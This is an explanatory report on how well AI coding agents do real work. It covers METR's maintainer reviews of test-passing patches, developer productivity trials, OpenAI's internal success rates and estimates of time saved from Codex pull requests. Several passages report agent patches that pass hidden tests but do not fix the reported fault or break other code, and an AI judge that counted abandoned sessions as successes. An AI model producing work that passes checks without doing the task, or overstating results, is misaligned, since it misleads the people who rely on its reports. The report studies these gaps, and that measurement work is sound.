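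A nonzero residual doesn't show what caused it, so researchers would have to change one thing at a time to find out, for example by clearing the agent's history while leaving its code alone. The residual also depends on how the task is divided into stages. A stage described as "correct the time-zone conversion" reveals where the fault is, and finding the fault may be the hardest part of the repair. The agent may also get more total time and more retries across separate stages than it does on the full task. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that two reasonable ways of dividing the same task could give residuals with opposite signs. They found no study that had carried out the whole procedure.

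## Maintainer reviews and trials with developers

Most of the success rates so far come from hidden tests. Maintainers who reviewed patches that had passed these tests would have rejected about half of them. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the fault, and others fixed it but left work for somebody else. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Newer models have probably reversed that result, but an attempt to measure the change ran into serious problems. Times in this section are people's working times, not agents' running times.

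### Patches that pass the tests

In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects whether they would accept patches written by AI agents. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

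The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of their projects restored to their state when each issue arose. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally accepted. They knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They may still have recognised a few human patches or guessed from the style that an AI had written others. Each maintainer saw the same issue several times with different patches, and METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

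The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much their decisions vary. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI patches that passed the hidden tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automatic scoring, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

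The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. With only one or two maintainers per project, the variation could reflect how strict each maintainer was as much as the projects' standards.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the hidden tests. OpenAI's audit makes that doubtful, since it found faulty tests in about 16% of the benchmark's tasks. But when METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR hadn't picked these patches at random, but correcting for the error rate estimated from them barely changed the results.

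### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others had passed the hidden tests but broke another part of the program or did not fix the problem in the issue. A maintainer might correct bad style in a few minutes, but if a patch doesn't fix the problem, the repair may have to start again from the diagnosis.

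Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its test-passing patches also failed to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of Anthropic's models.

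The maintainers objected to more than small details. They also rated how far each patch had come towards one they would accept. When METR counted every test-passing patch rated above 80% as a success, the models still scored only about half as high as under automatic scoring. About 85% of the human patches reached that level.

The reviews were lenient in one respect. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any. In normal work, a maintainer would often send back a patch without tests.

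### The effect on time horizons

METR also calculated 50% time horizons from the maintainers' decisions, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each task takes a person.

| Model | Horizon from hidden tests | Horizon from maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
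| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon shrank to about a seventh, although maintainers rejected only about half of the patches that passed. The drop is this large because success rates change slowly with task length. Suppose an agent passes the tests on half of its one-hour tasks and maintainers accept half of those patches. Its success rate drops to 25%. With the slope calculated earlier for GPT-5, 0.565 per doubling, the tasks would have to be ln(3)/0.565 = 1.94 doublings shorter to bring success back to 50%. The horizon would fall from an hour to about 16 minutes.

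The exact minutes are not reliable. The benchmark's shortest category covers everything under 15 minutes, so a horizon of two or eight minutes depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR is confident that automatic scoring makes these horizons much too long, but it can't tell whether horizons based on maintainers' decisions grow more slowly.

### One attempt without feedback

The agents in METR's study had no chance to revise their patches. A human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer, makes changes and resubmits the patch. The human patches in the study were the versions that projects had accepted after this process. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems with code quality and project conventions.

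Acceptance rates in everyday use are higher. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that projects eventually accepted more than 80% of pull requests written with Claude Code, and that people had to revise fewer than half of the agents' pull requests. These figures measure a different process, in which people choose the tasks and can correct the result. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 agent pull requests that acceptance alone is not enough to judge an agent, since it can depend on a reviewer's comments or on changes a person made directly.

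The newest model in the maintainer study dates from September 2025, and as of mid-November 2026, METR's list of short research reports, *Notes*, included no repeat with newer models. Newer models probably do better, but how much better is unknown. In a related test of general office work, Hong found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

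The study also covers few hard repairs. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, and fewer than one in ten SWE-bench Verified tasks are labeled as taking more than an hour.

### Tests and a rubric for larger tasks

An earlier study, described in METR's August 2025 *Research Update*, used larger tasks and an older model. It included 18 issues from two projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, 1.3 hours on average, and the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues alone, and METR scored its work with the maintainers' tests and with a rubric, a fixed list of defects to look for.

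The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then checked 15 of the agent's patches against the rubric and judged none ready to use. A patch could have several defects.

| Defect | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Central function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
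| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of the five defects. Apart from errors in the central function, the defects were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. Passing the tests was therefore a weak indicator of whether the rest of the work was done, although four patches are too few for a firm conclusion.

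One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The maintainer's version moves through the text and stops at the end of the section. The agent's version first checks the type of every input, then finds every possible cut in the whole text. A test that compares only the resulting text can't show which version fits the library better.

The same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better in the March 2026 study, where maintainers accepted some of its patches. It likely did worse in August partly because the tasks were larger and the rubric counted missing tests. Both August projects are large and have high standards, so a small company might accept code that they would reject.

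### Work that remains after the fix

In the calendar example, the agent needs to change only two lines to keep the weekly meeting at 9:00, but the repair is not finished until the agent has also made the changes the maintainer asks for. The maintainer may want a test for each clock change, so that a later edit can't bring the fault back, and a note in the documentation that repeated events follow local time. If the two lines duplicate code from elsewhere in the library, the maintainer may ask the agent to use the existing code instead.

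METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of the agent's 15 patches acceptable. The four patches that had passed the tests would need an average of 26 minutes, and at least 15 minutes each. The other 11 would therefore need about 48 minutes on average. These estimates are very rough, because the people who made them had not written the original solutions.

A maintainer needed 1.3 hours for the whole job in this sample, so a test-passing patch would save at most about 52 minutes, minus the time needed to read the patch and find its defects. A person would still have to spend about a third of the original time on patches that a benchmark would have counted as complete.

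An agent can do much of this work if asked. Its run then takes longer because it has to write and run the extra tests and fix any new failures. This work should be easier than finding a difficult fault, but METR points out that a patch is acceptable only when all its defects are fixed.

### Faults that reviewers miss

Maintainers also accept repairs that don't work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 accepted agent pull requests and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of these later fixes. At the time of acceptance, the changes that would need fixing differed little from the rest.

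A slow program can be especially hard to judge by reading its code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 accepted patches that were supposed to make programs faster. Eighteen did, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Of the 28 patches whose tests could be checked against the old code, 17 had tests that passed even without the fix, so those tests could not have shown the maintainer that the fix worked.

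The two studies show that a maintainer's decision measures something different from a hidden test, and that a repair can pass either check and fail the other. Neither study looks at hard repairs separately.

### The 2025 trial

Reviews of finished patches don't show how much time AI saves its users. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that measured this at METR between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, including bug repairs and new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took two hours on average.

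The developers first listed the issues they planned to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

Adjusted for the difficulty of the issues, as judged by the developers' forecasts, the estimated time per issue was 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%.

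Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more on giving the AI instructions, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code took about 9% of their time, and waiting took another 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and often read and tested the others before rejecting them. One developer spent at least an hour on an issue with AI before discarding everything and solving it by hand.

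The measured time includes changes that the developers made after a colleague reviewed their work. These changes took an average of 15 minutes with AI and nine without, a difference that could be due to chance. The measured time excludes the colleague's review, so the trial doesn't measure the total time spent checking a repair.

Becker and colleagues think the slowdown came partly from the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, and knowledge that nobody had written down. AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew well. The result therefore doesn't apply to a programmer repairing unfamiliar code.

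The study also provides little evidence about the hardest repairs, because the researchers asked for issues that would take no more than two hours and had developers split larger ones. One developer described the issues as ordinary work "sampled from the small end". A fault that takes days to find is difficult to split.

### Why the trial was hard to repeat

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and AI shortened their tasks by an estimated 18%, with a 95% interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% shorter, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

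METR believes the true savings were larger, because the trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

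Such long issues matter most for the hard tail, so the second trial probably underestimates the savings on hard repairs more than on routine ones. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If they gave up on the longest tasks, the measured average time without AI is too short, and AI's advantage looks smaller than it was.

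Developers' time is also harder to measure when agents work alone for long periods. If an agent spends 50 minutes on a repair while the developer does other work, and the developer then spends ten minutes checking the patch, the repair takes an hour in total but perhaps only ten minutes of the developer's time. Participants who worked on other tasks while an agent was running found it hard to say how much time to record.

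METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, a stronger claim than the intervals alone support. It also calls the trial's method unreliable. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a commentary on LessWrong, still calls the first trial the best evidence available and says it is unlikely to be repeated because AI tools are now so widely used.

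Surveying developers is easier than running a trial, but the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much faster AI makes them. In its survey on AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of people's work. A developer who uses AI to finish many minor repairs may be much faster without producing much more value.

### Trials with a fixed task

METR considered several other designs. Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same task would remove their choice of tasks.

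METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for training a language model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

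This trial compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI. Participants could measure their progress by timing the script, but someone looking for the cause of an intermittent crash often has no such measure. The task also has no equivalent of a maintainer's review. A similar trial for hard repairs could give developers the same difficult fault and time them until a maintainer accepted the patch.

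### Review as a bottleneck

Faster coding can also create more work for reviewers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies, covering January 2021 to March 2026, to compare changes at companies that adopted AI tools early with changes at those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 23% and lines added rose by 30%. The number of issues resolved did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%.

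Chen and Stratton trace this gap to code review. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. The companies were not assigned at random, so the comparison is valid only if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way. The results also cover all kinds of coding work and don't show how much of the extra review time went into hard repairs.

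## Company records of agents at work

Companies that use coding agents every day have records of real tasks, including the vague and awkward ones that benchmarks tend to leave out. At OpenAI in October 2026, agents working without help finished fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Benchmark horizons of about a working week would suggest a much higher success rate. Much of the difference may come from how task lengths are estimated and from tasks that nobody could have completed. Task lengths in this section are the times people would need, except in the part on agent hours.

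### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete the work that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate of unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

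Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring mostly means noticing that something has gone wrong, while serving code has to be correct and usually fast. A repair involves finding a problem and then writing correct code, so neither figure is a success rate for repairs.

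### How OpenAI classified tasks and outcomes

Benchmarks have hidden tests, and METR's also has some timed human attempts, but OpenAI has neither for its researchers' daily work. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes an earlier version of its method. An AI agent classified the records of past sessions, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The success rates covered only tasks whose real outcome OpenAI could establish. The chart also left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

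Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 have no clear outcome. Counting only the clear outcomes gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. The uncertain cases may also not be typical. A researcher who gives up on an investigation may leave no record of the failure, whereas a patch added to the company's code is clearly recorded.

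OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports don't form a single series.

### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring makes up a tenth of its work and serving the rest, its overall success rate is 30%. If monitoring grows to four tenths, the rate rises to 47%, even though the agent's ability has not changed.

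The mix of work at OpenAI did change. The September report used Epoch AI's categories of research work to sort the text that agents produced. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in monitoring and technical help. This change in the mix could have raised the average success rate, as in the example.

But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would have lowered the percentage. Within the four-to-eight-hour group, the October tasks may have been vaguer or more complicated than the March ones. The rise from 13% to 35% could therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved. It does show that, by October, researchers could leave agents alone with more of the work they chose to delegate.

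### How often people had to help

OpenAI found that in the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly describes these as tasks estimated to take a person that long. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described them as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but OpenAI's finding doesn't show how long the agents ran.

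An agent that can't finish a task alone may still complete it with help. If more than half of the successes in October had also needed an intervention, the 35% unaided success rate would mean a total above 70%. The real total was probably lower, because agents needed less help by then. The two reports also used different methods. An intervention could range from a one-line hint to a new diagnosis, which takes much more of a person's time.

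This also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern" even though agents still failed most long tasks on their own. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so the system doesn't have to work unaided to meet the definition.

The September report's closest evidence on repair concerns research infrastructure, the shared systems on which OpenAI runs its experiments. OpenAI staff said agents were very good at troubleshooting these systems. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people that received those requests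 instead. Agents have evidently taken over many of these repairs, but the requests that disappeared may have been mostly easy ones.

### Agent hours

Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than people there worked. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. By October, they ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

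These totals add together the running time of agents that work at the same time. An average of 5.7 workdays is about 46 hours of running time a day, or roughly two agents running around the clock. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once. A researcher could therefore reach 46 hours in a day without any single run lasting more than an hour.

eWeek points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much research. Experiments per researcher did reach a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown.

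Spending is no better a measure of progress. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. EconoTimes reports that the increase can come from more activity, more expensive models, or changes in how the models and harnesses behave.

Researchers value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months. Those interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". The 2025 trial showed that such answers don't reliably measure the time saved.

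### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argued in November 2026 that records from OpenAI and Google imply much shorter time horizons at an 80% success rate than benchmarks do. To estimate the benchmark horizons, Naam converted scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, into time horizons on METR's scale.

Naam matched each company's records with the converted estimate for the same model. The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compared the records with the best models available on 1 September, whose converted horizon was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A comparison with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario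 of very rapid AI progress, gave ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists that card as updated on 13 October. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, although some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. This is consistent with a short internal horizon, but an agent could also do long tasks reliably without speeding up the whole process if something else limits the speed of that process.

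METR's curve offers a rough check on the OpenAI figure. Suppose the tasks in each group all have the length at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one. The second length is exactly double the first, so the slope is the difference between the logarithms of the odds of success. For October, it is

*β* = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.16 + 0.62 = 0.46

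The same calculation for March gives a slope of 0.69. The horizons then follow as they did for GPT-5.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. It barely grew after March, which agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The 50% horizon, however, grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is not much slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's latest tasks.

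The 80% horizons are fragile because they are far shorter than any task in the calculation. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16. The slightly worse result would have made the agents look more reliable because it would have made the curve steeper. The 50% horizon would have changed by only about eight minutes.

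### Objections to the comparison

Naam's article responds to three objections, which could explain different amounts of the gap. One is that the ECI may not be the best starting point. The accuracy of a horizon converted from an index depends on how well the two measures agree, and they are hardest to compare for the strongest models, where METR's own estimates are least certain. METR's later evaluations can be used to check the result without the index. If recent models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, their 80% horizon should be about 7 to 10 hours, well below Naam's 26.7 hours. But that is still 35 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes, so the conversion can't account for most of the gap.

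Another objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it has no permission to change, or to improve a result that is already as good as it can be. Benchmark developers try to remove such tasks, but company records still include them. If more than 20% of tasks at every length are impossible, no agent can reach an 80% success rate at any length.

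Even a smaller share of impossible tasks would greatly lengthen the 80% horizon. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks in each group were impossible, agents would have completed 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 41% of the possible longer ones. The implied 80% horizon would roughly double, from 16 to 34 minutes. With 30% impossible, it would be about 78 minutes. The true share is unknown, but 30% is conceivable, since OpenAI judged about that share of SWE-bench Pro to be broken even after the benchmark's developers had selected the tasks.

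The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published records of the same kind. This objection matters for the ratios of 133 and 177, because the best model on 1 September may not have been one that OpenAI's or Google's staff were using. It matters much less for the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's records with an estimate for the same model.

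Anthropic's published measure can't settle the question. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The 26% is a share of all the work, weighted by human time and based partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so the two figures can't be converted into each other.

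Whose time is counted may explain more of the gap than any of these objections. METR's contractors, who were new to the code, took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems, a 12-minute task at OpenAI could count as one to nearly four hours on METR's scale. Naam's ratio of 133 would then shrink to between 7 and 27. If a substantial share of the tasks were also impossible, the gap could disappear.

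Naam's ratios are therefore poor estimates of how much benchmarks exaggerate. But OpenAI's success rates, which don't depend on the conversion, support the more practical part of the argument, that an agent with a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks can still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that people at a company give it. The newer tasks from Kinniment and colleagues may represent such work better.

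### Contributions to Codex

Some researchers estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI, instead of measuring success rates. Epoch AI did this for Codex, whose code is public. It analysed 7,524 accepted pull requests from April 2025 to mid-June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors.

Three AI models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimated how long each change would take one experienced engineer who knew the code and had no AI tools. They read each change's description, the messages that accompanied the edits, and a sample of the changed code. Epoch AI took the median estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days on which the contributor had recorded edits. It then added up each contributor's hours for each day.

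| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of estimated work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

In the last quarter, contributors produced at least 24 hours' worth of estimated work on about 69 of 844 days, which nobody could do by hand in a day. The 2.0% for the first quarter represents only two such days, so the rise since the summer of 2025 is the more reliable part of the trend.

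The exact percentages depend on the three models used as judges. They ranked the changes in nearly the same order, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the combined estimates are double the true times, a day estimated at 24 hours of human work contains only 12, which a person could do without AI. Epoch AI repeated the estimates for 20 changes with more reasoning and got similar results. It had no real human times to compare them with, so the repeat shows that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate.

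How hours are assigned to days can also produce impossible totals. An engineer who works on a change for three days but records the edits only on the last day appears to have done three days' work in one. This can happen without AI, but it would explain the rise only if contributors had changed their habits.

### METR's analysis of Claude Code transcripts

Epoch AI adapted its method from a study in which METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions. Seven members of METR's technical staff had produced them in January 2026. For each person and day, the study calculated

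time savings factor = (estimated time without AI) / (estimated time with AI)

The time with AI is the person's working time, not the agent's running time. The study divided the day into ten-minute periods and counted each period in which the person typed at least one message, counting it only once even if they used several sessions. The measure is rough because a single message adds ten minutes even if the person then leaves, and half an hour spent reading a patch without typing may add nothing.

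GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful results without AI. GPT-5's instructions excluded failed or abandoned work, setting up the agents, and fixing trivial faults that the agent had introduced. The person's time on failed attempts still counted, so a long failed repair lowered the factor.

The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. Working on several tasks in parallel may raise the factor, but seven people are too few to show this. The 2025 trial would not have detected any such benefit, because the developers in it completed one issue at a time.

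METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 estimates by staff. GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and most were too high. GPT-5 tended to count a session as successful when the user had simply left it, and it could count the same work twice if the user started again in a new session. Several staff members also estimated their own daily time savings, and every estimate was below the calculated factor. These self-estimates are also weak evidence, but like the comparison, they suggest that the calculated factor is too high.

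### Why such estimates give only an upper bound

Even a perfect estimate of human time would overstate what AI saves, because people do different work when they have AI. Suppose an engineer spends four hours with an agent and finishes a repair that would take six hours by hand, plus a display of error statistics that would take 14. The time savings factor is 20 divided by four, or 5. But without AI, the engineer would have made the repair and not built the display. If the display is useless, AI has saved two hours, not 16, and the real factor is 1.5. If the display has some value, the real factor is between 1.5 and 5.

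In METR's sample, about three and a half of one staff member's eight pull requests were work that the person would not have done without AI, and those pull requests made up about 47% of the estimated hours. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound because Codex's contributors would have built less, or built differently, without AI.

The factor also covers only the work people do with the agent. If someone spends four hours coding with an agent at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings, the day's output would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the factor for the whole day is 20/8, or 2.5. People also tend to give agents the tasks they expect agents to do well, so transcripts contain little evidence about the repairs people keep for themselves.

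METR calls its result a "soft" upper bound, and the bound may not hold for an individual hard repair. In the payment example, an engineer spends most of four hours discovering that two processes retry the same request, and the final change may be only a few lines long. A model given mainly the changed code could easily rate this as a half-hour job. METR's judge does receive a summary of the investigation, but it is instructed to estimate how long an engineer with "full context" would need, so its estimate could leave out much of the time spent finding the fault.
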